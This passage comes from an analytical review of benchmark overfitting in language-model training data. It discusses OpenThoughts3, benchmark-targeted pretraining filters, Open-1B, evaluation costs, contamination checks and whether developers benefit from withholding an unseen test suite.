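The team collected native Korean prompts partly because models trained on translations handle everyday language poorly. It then dropped the category of everyday questions because adding more of them lowered the held-in scores. The researchers concede that limited benchmark coverage may partly explain this result. None of the held-out benchmarks focuses on casual Korean, so the team couldn't use them to check whether dropping the category was a mistake.

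### OpenThoughts3

Yi-Sang's competition-style problems came from OpenThoughts, a project whose data search was about ten times as large. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) report in *OpenThoughts* that they ran more than 1,000 experiments to build the third version of the dataset. In each, they generated 31,600 questions with worked answers, finetuned the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on them, and measured its average score on eight benchmarks. They compared these scores to settle one stage at a time: which sources to take questions from, how many sources to mix, how to filter the questions, how many answers to collect for each, and which model should write the answers.

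The OpenThoughts researchers ran four other benchmarks only after these experiments were over. The table shows how much the final model, OpenThinker3-7B, gained over the Qwen model it started from.

| Skill | Development suite | Unseen suite |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | AIME 2024 +54.0, AMC 2023 +40.5, MATH500 +19.2 | AIME 2025 +45.3, HMMT February 2025 +40.7 |
| Code | LiveCodeBench to May 2024 +28.3, CodeElo +25.5, CodeForces +22.0 | LiveCodeBench from June 2024 +35.4 |
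| Science and other subjects | JEEBench +38.5, GPQA Diamond +29.1 | Humanity's Last Exam, multiple choice −2.5 |
| **Average** | **+32.1** | **+29.7** |

The transfer ratio is 0.92, and Guha and colleagues conclude that the model generalises well. The evidence for mathematics and code is good but limited, because two of the four unseen benchmarks are later editions of tests in the development suite. AIME 2025 has new problems in the same form as AIME 2024, and the two LiveCodeBench sets differ only in the dates of their problems. As with GSM8K and GSM1k, similar results on both editions don't rule out a gain specific to one style of problem.

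Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions across many subjects, is the only unseen benchmark that is really different in kind. The score fell from the original Qwen model's 12.7 to 10.2 after training. This is weak evidence of harm, because none of the eight trained models in the comparison beat the original and the test was probably too hard for all of them. But it also means there is no useful unseen benchmark to check the large science gains against.

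OpenThinker3 leads NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano-8B, the next-best model with open data, by 0.7 points on the development suite and by 5.1 on the unseen suite. This comparison gives no sign that OpenThinker3's data fitted the development suite unusually closely. Most of the 5.1-point lead comes from HMMT, a mathematics tournament with few problems, so the exact size of that lead is unreliable.

Choosing sources that scored well by luck was probably a minor problem too. In the first stage, the team tried 27 sources of code questions. The overall averages have standard errors of around 0.4 points, so if all 27 sources were equally good, the best score would be less than a point too high. The actual difference between the best and worst sources was 17.2 points.

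A more serious concern is that the findings may not extend beyond the skills tested. Guha and colleagues found that mixing the two best code sources gave an average score of 41.3, while mixing sixteen gave 36.4. They concluded that the quality of the sources mattered more than their diversity. One of the two winning sources consists of competitive programming questions, and all three code benchmarks in the development suite test competitive programming, as does the unseen one. The sixteen sources might have been better for maintaining large programs, for example, but neither suite could have shown this. In a related experiment, the researchers limit their doubts about question diversity to the kinds of reasoning they measured.

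As with Yi-Sang, the ablation results in the main text are all averages over the development benchmarks. The unseen scores therefore support the final recipe, but they don't show which of its choices also helped on the unseen benchmarks.

### Fitting pretraining data to benchmarks on purpose

The projects described so far tried to avoid overfitting. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, Mizrahi and colleagues (2025) deliberately fitted the data to benchmarks and measured the effect on other benchmarks. They argue that developers already fit data to benchmarks indirectly when they keep adjusting a filter until the scores improve.

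Their method, benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR), selects web pages that resemble benchmark questions:

1. Take example questions from the target benchmarks and a sample of 10 million web documents, and convert each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. For every example question, rank the documents by similarity. A document's score is the best rank that any question gives it.
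3. Train a small classifier to recognise the top 10% of documents, and run it on the whole collection.
4. Keep the highest-scoring documents until they make up 10% of the tokens.

The team used two lists with no benchmark in common. Core has ten of the most popular tests, including MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and TriviaQA. Noncore has 39 others, taken from the evaluation suite of the DataComp-LM project. The team trained more than 500 models to compare filters at different scales. The table shows the largest models, which have 7 billion parameters and were trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, for two collections of web text.

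| Filter | Core, DCLM-RefinedWeb | Noncore, DCLM-RefinedWeb | Core, Nemotron-CC | Noncore, Nemotron-CC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 44.2 | 64.9 | 45.0 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 64.8 | 46.3 | 65.9 | 50.4 |
| BETR aimed at Noncore | 65.0 | 46.4 | 66.6 | 50.6 |
| BETR aimed at Core | 66.5 | 44.2 | 67.5 | 48.5 |

The DCLM-Baseline filter selected most of OLMo 2's pretraining text. Compared with that filter, targeting Core when choosing data raised the Core average by 1.7 and 1.6 points in the two collections but lowered the Noncore average by 2.1 and 1.9. The transfer ratio is about −1.2 in both. On DCLM-RefinedWeb, Noncore scores fell in all five groups of skills, from reading comprehension to symbolic problem solving.

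Compared with no filter, a filter aimed at Core gained 3.2 points on Core and nothing on Noncore when applied to DCLM-RefinedWeb. On Nemotron-CC, it gained 2.6 points on Core and 3.5 on Noncore, a transfer ratio of 1.3. The same filter can therefore look harmful, useless or broadly helpful, depending on the comparison. For a developer choosing between two good filters, the earlier comparison with another filter matters most, because few developers would seriously consider using none.

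However, DCLM-Baseline may have an unfair advantage on Noncore. Its makers tested candidate versions against benchmarks, and Noncore comes from their own suite. Some tests that are unseen for the version of BETR that targets Core may therefore be development benchmarks for DCLM-Baseline.

Comparing the two versions of BETR mostly avoids this problem. In the two collections, the version aimed at Core scores 1.5 and 0.9 points higher on Core than the version aimed at Noncore, and 2.2 and 2.1 points lower on Noncore. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the Noncore version also used test questions as targets, while the Core version used only training questions. This probably made little difference, because in a smaller experiment, using Core's test questions as targets instead of its training questions raised the Core average only from 62.3 to 62.4.

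In that small experiment, removing text that overlapped with the Core test questions changed the average by just 0.2 points, so leaked answers can't explain much of the gain. Selection bias can't easily explain it either, because the pattern reverses when the target changes. The gain is partly specific to the targeted benchmarks, and it comes from ordinary web pages that merely resemble their questions.

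### How narrow and broad targets differ

Mizrahi and colleagues also targeted the filter at one Core benchmark at a time, using 7-billion-parameter models trained on 140 billion tokens. Each version got the highest score on its target benchmark, or came within noise of it, but some did badly on other benchmarks. Targeting HellaSwag gave 61.5 on HellaSwag but 28.7 on MMLU, where guessing scores 25. Targeting all ten benchmarks together gave 59.9 on HellaSwag and 48.9 on MMLU. These results are a reason not to let a single benchmark guide a filter.

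When Mizrahi and colleagues targeted a growing number of Noncore benchmarks, the average on the Core benchmarks, none of which was a target, stayed flat from one to five targets and then rose steadily. With all 39 Noncore benchmarks as targets, it matched or beat DCLM-Baseline. A broad development suite therefore gives some protection, but ten benchmarks covering knowledge, common sense and language, a fairly typical choice, were still too narrow. Mizrahi and colleagues note that some other data-selection methods optimise for only one or two tasks.

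The BETR paper interprets its results as an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being reliable once people make it a target. It adds that BETR only speeds up what ordinary development does anyway. The first point fits the evidence well, and the second is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it. Comparing a few dozen mixes gives a team much less control over its data than ranking every document by its similarity to a benchmark.

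Targeting could also cause a larger loss than the two points seen here. Even the web pages that BETR ranked highest were only moderately similar to the benchmark questions. Developers who generate new problems in the style of GSM8K or MATH can match the benchmark questions much more closely.

### Open-1B and an inherited list

A benchmark can also keep the label "held-out" after the decisions it was withheld from have been made. *Open-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) presents a model from the company Gensyn with 1.6 billion parameters, trained on 400 billion tokens. The paper evaluates it on the same benchmarks as OLMo 2 and keeps OLMo 2's division into development and held-out tests, with AGIEval, GSM8K, MMLU-Pro and TriviaQA as the held-out ones.

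For OLMo 2, the division between development and unseen benchmarks recorded which scores Ai2 had avoided while choosing data. Open-1B's developers instead combined four public datasets and set each one's share by its size on disk, without using benchmark scores. All the benchmarks are therefore equally unseen with respect to those proportions, and MMLU is no more a development benchmark than TriviaQA.

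But the developers also relied on other people's filters. Two-thirds of the mix is DCLM-Baseline, and another 13% is FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. As with OLMo 2's borrowed data, whether a benchmark is really unseen depends partly on whether it guided those filters, and OLMo 2's list doesn't show which benchmarks did. The description of the evaluation also doesn't indicate whether anyone at Gensyn consulted the four held-out scores during development.

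The results don't answer the question either. The model scored 1.5 on GSM8K and 11.7 on MMLU-Pro, where guessing gives about 10. Its only held-out score clearly above chance is 30.0 on TriviaQA. That is 20 points below the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 after pretraining, but OLMo 2 was trained on ten times as many tokens, so the difference is very little evidence about the choice of data.

Open-1B is unusual because anyone can rerun a step of its training on ordinary hardware and check that the result matches exactly. This can prove which data the developers trained on and in what order, but readers still depend on the developers' account of which benchmark scores people had looked at before the run began.

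### What developers declare, and what they leave out

Guha et al. and Son et al. each name the benchmarks they consulted and the ones they withheld, and say when they ran the withheld ones. The OLMo 2 team asked all developers to do this, and neither Guha et al. nor Son et al. had to release anything commercially sensitive to do it.

When a report names no withheld benchmarks, the developer may have had none, or may have had some and not mentioned them. Ai2 said that Tülu 3 had no unseen safety evaluation, but did not say whether it had an unseen suite for Olmo 3's finished models.

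When a company publishes a model's weights but not its data, outsiders can be unsure even which benchmarks it used during development, as the Tülu 3 team found with Llama 3.1. Meta may also have kept a private unseen suite, and outsiders would have no way of knowing.

Readers have even less information about closed models. Donaghy and colleagues point out that users of models such as GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok can't see how the companies developed them. These companies may still withhold benchmarks, since they have the same reasons as anyone else to want an honest measure of progress, and a private test is easier to protect if nobody outside knows it exists. But outsiders can't use unreported tests to interpret the published scores.

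If a developer hasn't declared which benchmarks it used during development and which it withheld, it is safest to assume that any popular benchmark that existed during training may have guided the choice of data. Questions written after the model's release are better evidence.

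## What the separation costs and whether it is worth it

An unseen suite requires a developer to build extra benchmarks and use computation to run them. The developer also gives up the information those benchmarks would have provided during development, and so discovers some faults too late to fix them in that release. Computation is the easiest of these burdens to calculate and often the smallest.

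### The cost of running the benchmarks

The number of tokens a model has to write is

models × benchmarks × questions per benchmark × answers per question × tokens per answer.

Suppose the unseen suite has seven benchmarks with 2,000 questions each, and the model answers each question once. The model has 8 billion parameters, and one graphics processor (GPU) generates 2,000 tokens a second while processing many questions at once. That speed is an assumption, and real speeds vary severalfold. A GPU costs $2 an hour, the price Ettinger and colleagues use for Olmo 3.

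| Models scored | Answers of 500 tokens | Answers of 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Final model only | 1 GPU-hour, $2 | 19 GPU-hours, $39 |
| Final model and 100 ablations | 98 GPU-hours, $200 | 1,960 GPU-hours, $3,900 |
| The same, with five checkpoints of each | 490 GPU-hours, $980 | 9,800 GPU-hours, $19,600 |

The longer answers are typical of reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer.

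The cost of training the ablations gives these figures some scale. Ettinger and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 at 7,700 tokens per second per GPU. At that speed, finetuning on a billion tokens costs about $72, and 100 such runs cost $7,200. Scoring all of them on the unseen suite would add about 3% if the answers are short and more than half if they are long. (If the training examples also contain long reasoning, training costs more and the share is smaller.)

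Olmo 3's development shows how much time evaluation can take. To finetune the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, the team tried four learning rates in parallel, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours. It then spent about 12 hours on evaluation, merging models and confirming the choice of checkpoint. The training comes to 36,864 GPU-hours, or about $74,000. Ettinger and colleagues don't break down the 12 hours or say how many GPUs were in use, but even if all 1,024 GPUs in the cluster had been busy, those hours would have cost about $25,000. They say evaluation takes a larger share of computation after pretraining, partly because reasoning models write long answers.

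The team spent those 12 hours on evaluations it needed before it could continue. An unseen suite runs after the choices are final, so it doesn't have to delay training. If cost grows in proportion to parameters, one run of the example suite would cost about $160 for a reasoning model of Olmo 3's size, or 0.2% of the cost of the finetuning sweep.

### Savings from asking fewer questions

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 shorten evaluations by selecting questions. Many use item response theory, a statistical method from human testing that estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty from past results. In its simplest form, a model with ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly with probability 1/(1 + exp(β − θ)). An evaluator can use these estimates to choose informative questions and then estimate the full score from the model's answers. *Efficient Benchmarking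 in Production* (2026) studies a situation close to a data team's, where a developer uses past results to pick a fixed set of questions and reuses it for later versions of the same AI agent.

*Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports using over 80% fewer evaluation tokens with no loss in how well the results predict performance on other tests. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) cites a method that needs up to 90% fewer questions, but notes that such methods typically require a bank of questions with known difficulties. A new benchmark may have no past results from which to estimate those difficulties.

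Estimating a model's full score from a subset of questions can require earlier models' results on those questions. This is a particular problem for unseen suites, since the best ones contain new questions. According to *Scales++* (2025), the earlier method tinyBenchmarks estimated full scores with an average error of 2%, but relied on results from 319 existing models. *Scales++* reduces the setup needed by a factor of 18. *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (2026) gets useful estimates from only five earlier models by also considering which wrong option each model chose, though this works only for multiple-choice tests.

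Careful selection may not be much better than choosing questions at random. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) tested two selection rules, and neither reliably beat random choice. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on 70 benchmarks, including its own, BestRand. BestRand takes a few models that need little compute and runs them on a pool of questions. It then draws many random subsets of the pool and keeps the one on which the models' scores are closest to their scores on the whole pool. The table gives the average error in points.

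| Share of questions kept | Text benchmarks, random | Text benchmarks, BestRand | Agent benchmarks, random | Agent benchmarks, BestRand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7.4 | 6.3 | 13.3 | 11.9 |
| 10% | 3.2 | 2.7 | 5.5 | 4.8 |
| 50% | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.6 |

In the same comparison, tinyBenchmarks had an error of 3.3 points on text benchmarks with 10% of the questions, slightly worse than random choice.

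A random subset is occasionally far off. Models tend to find the same questions hard, so an unusually easy subset raises all their scores together, and testing more models doesn't average this out. In a data ablation, though, the shared error cancels because both versions answer the same questions. On the simplifying assumptions that Ling and colleagues make, the remaining error in the difference between two models has a standard deviation of

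σ·√(2(1 − ρ))·√((N − k)/(k(N − 1))).

Here N is the number of questions in the benchmark, k the number kept, σ the standard deviation of a model's scores on single questions, and ρ the correlation between the two models' results. If a developer keeps 200 of 2,000 questions, both models answer half the questions correctly and ρ is 0.75, the formula gives 2.4 points. That is accurate enough to confirm the 9-point gain from Tülu 3's mathematics data on DeepMind Mathematics, but most of the differences in the Tülu 3 ablations were much smaller.

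Another way to save on evaluation is to predict a benchmark's scores without running it, as *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) proposes. This would defeat the purpose of an unseen suite, because a prediction based on other scores assumes that the usual relationship between benchmarks holds, and overfitting breaks that relationship. But a prediction could be a useful baseline, since a measured unseen score far below it would give the developer a reason to look for overfitting.

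### What it cost to build HREF

Building a benchmark can cost far more than running it, especially if no program can check the answers. To build HREF, the test of general requests in Tülu 3's unseen suite, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2024) hired experts to write 4,258 instructions in eleven categories, each with a reference response. They then had to find an automatic judge whose verdicts matched people's.

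The HREF paper used 438 instructions, each with responses from four models drawn from a pool of 32. (Tülu 3 mentions 16 models, but 16 is the number of annotators in the HREF paper.) Each response was paired with one from Llama 3.1 405B Instruct, and each of the 1,752 pairs received four human judgments. A judgment took about 180 seconds on average, and annotators earned $16 an hour, so the work took about 350 hours and cost about $5,600, not counting the qualification test that 50 candidates took.

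Lyu and colleagues don't say what the instructions and references cost. At 15 minutes each and the same hourly pay, they would have cost about $17,000, but experts probably charge more.

The judging procedure agreed with people 69.4% of the time, while people agreed with each other 67% of the time. The 69.4% is probably slightly too high because of selection bias, since the team used the same judgments to choose the best of several methods for each category and to measure agreement. The same judge agreed with people 67.9% of the time when it used the human references in every category, and 66.2% of the time when it used no references.

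The effort produced information that a single average would have hidden. Preference tuning raised Tülu 3 8B's HREF score from 17.0 to 33.2 and its brainstorming score from 1.5 to 40.9, but its score for reasoning over numerical data fell from 53.9 to 19.9. The 70-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern, and its score on numerical data fell from 60.4 to 25.4.

Most developers can avoid this expense by using existing benchmarks. All four benchmarks in the held-out suite for Olmo 3's base models were already public.

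### Information and time

A team can't use withheld benchmarks to choose between data mixes. One effect is that its comparisons are less precise. If the team has twelve development benchmarks and seven unseen ones, all equally noisy and with independent errors, averaging all nineteen would give about a fifth less noise than averaging only the twelve. The team could get a similar improvement by adding questions to its development suite.

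The loss is more serious when a withheld benchmark covers something that the development suite misses. If Lambert and colleagues had consulted IFEval-OOD during development, they would have seen that the persona data did not help with unfamiliar constraints, and could have added data with more varied constraints. But they would then have needed a third benchmark to check whether the new data helped beyond the first two.

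Withholding a benchmark from development hurts most when it is the only good one for a skill. The developer must then either develop that skill without feedback or release the model without an independent test of it. In other cases, withholding mostly delays the information, since the benchmark can join the development suite for the next model.

The delay also has a drawback, because a fault that the unseen suite reveals after release stays in that release. Lambert and colleagues, for example, noticed the LaTeX answers on DeepMind Mathematics only after development. If LaTeX was the main reason that the gains on MATH did not carry over, a modest number of examples with plain-text answers might have fixed much of the problem. But if they had made that change before release and run the test again, DeepMind Mathematics would have become a development benchmark.

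A developer can reduce this risk without giving up the whole suite. Someone outside the data team could run it before release and report only the share of answers that the scoring program failed to read. A high share would reveal a broken format but give the data team very little information about which data mix is better.

Another option is a follow-up release, such as Olmo 3.1 Think 32B. Its three extra weeks of reinforcement learning on 224 GPUs cost about $226,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. Ettinger and colleagues wanted to improve the model further, not fix a fault found by an unseen suite, but the release shows that a developer doesn't have to wait for the next model family to make improvements, though late ones can be expensive.

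### What the alternatives catch

Developers have other protections against overfitting, each of which works against some of its causes.

| Method | Selection bias | Benchmark-specific gain | Contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| More development tasks | Reduces it | Reduces it if the tasks differ enough | Limits the effect of one leaked benchmark |
| Noise filtering | Reduces it | No effect | No effect |
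| Withheld questions from the same benchmark | Detects it | Misses it | Detects it only if those questions have not leaked |
| Newly written questions in the same style | Detects it | Misses it | Detects it |
| Private test set | Detects it if nobody tunes to the scores | Detects it only if the test differs enough | Detects it |
| Text prediction on new documents | Misses it | May show a side effect | Can't identify a leaked benchmark |
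| Unseen suite of different benchmarks | Detects it | Detects it if the benchmarks differ enough | Detects it only if the unseen benchmarks have not leaked |

The Olmo 3 team enlarged its development suite and removed sources of noise from it. The team measured each benchmark's signal-to-noise ratio using the last 50 checkpoints of OLMo 2 13B and ten models from other developers, trained with about the same amount of computation. As a result, it replaced samples of 1,000 questions with full test sets where it could.

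The team dropped BoolQ because models tended to alternate between favouring yes and favouring no. It kept CruxEval, which asks for the input or output of a short program, but reported it separately because its noise would have dominated the average for code. It also allowed more attempts per problem on programming tests.

These changes make it less likely that the choice between two data mixes depends on chance. They don't address gains that are specific to the benchmark, and a less noisy benchmark could even make such gains look more convincing.

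A language model can cheaply write new questions for detecting leaked benchmark answers. In *Skywork*, Wei, Zhao and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write problems and solutions resembling those in GSM8K. They then compared various models' loss on these problems, on GSM8K's training questions and on its test questions. Loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to each token, so a lower value means better prediction.

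A model that has seen none of the training questions, test questions or GPT-4's questions should predict all three sets about equally well. Llama 2 13B had losses between 1.33 and 1.38 on all three. Qwen-14B had a loss of 0.42 on the training questions and 1.03 on the test questions, so it had probably trained on the training questions or very similar data. Aquila2-34B had a loss of 0.78 on the test questions and 1.29 on GPT-4's, which suggests that the test questions had leaked into its training data. These models are old, but the method works for any model whose token probabilities are available. It can show what a model trained on, although it doesn't measure how far the resulting skill extends.

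Lyu and colleagues keep HREF's 4,258 evaluation instructions secret. They also use a judge that they can run on their own computers, because sending the questions to another company's model could leak them. For development, they offer 430 public instructions that cover eight of HREF's eleven categories.

Scores on the public and private sets had a rank correlation of 0.98 across the models tested. This is reassuring, but it doesn't show that the two sets would rank two data mixes the same way when their scores differ by only a point or two. The models ranged from very weak to very strong, with private scores between 5 and 50, and almost any two sensible tests would rank such models similarly.

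To address benchmark overfitting, Wei and colleagues propose testing how well models predict newly published text. They collected Chinese documents on subjects such as technology, films and finance, all published after 1 September 2023, when the training data for most of the models they compared was already complete. The test needs no human answers, and a leaked set of documents is easy to replace.

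The Skywork team trained an early version of its model on a billion tokens of exercises and other data resembling benchmark questions. The model's GSM8K score rose from 6.9 to 40.7, and its score on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, rose from 28.3 to 50.8. But its loss on English web text worsened from 1.86 to 2.09, a side effect that neither benchmark would have shown.

A model could learn real mathematics from exercises and still become worse at predicting ordinary web pages, so the higher loss doesn't mean that the mathematics gain was false. Text prediction is a useful check for general damage to a base model, but it can't replace a second mathematics test. It also works poorly for chat models, because their later training teaches them to answer rather than to continue web text.

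### Four claims behind an unseen suite

The argument for withholding a suite of different benchmarks can be set out as four claims:

1. Developers make enough data choices to overfit their development benchmarks.
2. An unseen suite detects the overfitting.
3. The results improve later decisions.
4. The cost is small compared with the cost of training.

### Do developers make enough choices to overfit?

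Developers test many changes when building models and datasets. Ai2's *olmo-eval* (2026), which introduces a tool for testing models during development, describes a loop in which developers rerun the benchmarks after every change to the data, architecture or settings. The OpenThoughts team ran more than 1,000 experiments to build one dataset.

The best objection to keeping evaluation suites unseen is that ImageNet and Kaggle test sets showed little overfitting after years of reuse. If thousands of attempts caused so little overfitting there, a few hundred data ablations should not cause much either. This is probably right about selection bias.

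But developers of language models can overfit without making many choices. In the Skywork experiment, one billion well-chosen tokens added 34 points on GSM8K. Tülu 3's persona data alone added 19 points on IFEval and none on IFEval-OOD. The claim should therefore focus more on how closely data can match a benchmark than on the number of choices.

The new tool from Ai2 gives each score a standard error and the smallest difference that can be reliably detected, and it compares checkpoints question by question. These checks should prevent many mistakes due to luck, but a gain like the one from the persona data would pass all of them.

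### Does an unseen suite detect it?

One objection is that a finished model's scores on the development benchmarks and the unseen suite are hard to interpret together. A gain on the development benchmarks can fail to carry over to the unseen suite because a benchmark is difficult or answers are misread, and it can carry over only because two tests share a format.

Ablations and closely matched pairs of benchmarks, such as IFEval and IFEval-OOD, remove much of this uncertainty. They can reveal a large gain that is specific to one benchmark, but the smaller differences in Tülu 3's ablations remained unclear.

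The unseen suite works well only if the developer also saves and scores some ablated models, though not necessarily all 100 in the cost example. The sources most likely to cause trouble are those that most resemble a development benchmark, and the team knows which those are because it often wrote them. Scoring the final model and five ablations would cost about $12 with short answers and about $230 with long ones.

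### Do the results improve later decisions?

The claim that withholding benchmarks leads to better data has the least evidence, and none of it is direct, because nobody has compared teams that withhold benchmarks with similar teams that don't. Ai2's record is mixed. The Olmo 3 team used persona data for instruction following again without publishing a test of that choice on unfamiliar constraints.

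Members of the Tülu 3 team followed up the IFEval-OOD result with IFBench and its training constraints, which Olmo 3's developers later used. The Tülu 3 members might have done this anyway, but the result on an unseen evaluation gave them a specific reason to.

The results can also be useful when the original developer changes nothing. Ai2 has published Tülu 3's persona data, so other teams can train on it. The IFEval-OOD result gives those teams a reason to expect less from the data than the IFEval score suggests.

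### Is the cost small compared with training?

Keeping the unseen suite separate is clearly worth the cost for a large project. Running the suite costs almost nothing compared with the $2.75 million for Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. Even building a benchmark like HREF, which the rough estimate above puts at $23,000, would add less than 1% to that figure.

The objection is stronger for small teams. A team that finetunes 8-billion-parameter models for $72 a run can't spend thousands of dollars on a new benchmark, and if its models write long answers, scoring every ablation could add more than half to its training bill. It can still use public benchmarks and score only a few models. This gives less protection against contamination, but the team can find many of the gains that don't carry over to another test.

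Withholding a benchmark deprives a developer of information during development, and a larger budget does not reduce that loss. The developer should therefore choose which benchmarks to withhold by considering how much information it would lose. If a skill has two good benchmarks, the developer should normally withhold one, especially if the training data imitates the other. If a skill has only one, the developer will usually do better to use it during development and to state plainly, as Ai2 did for safety in Tülu 3, that there was no unseen test.
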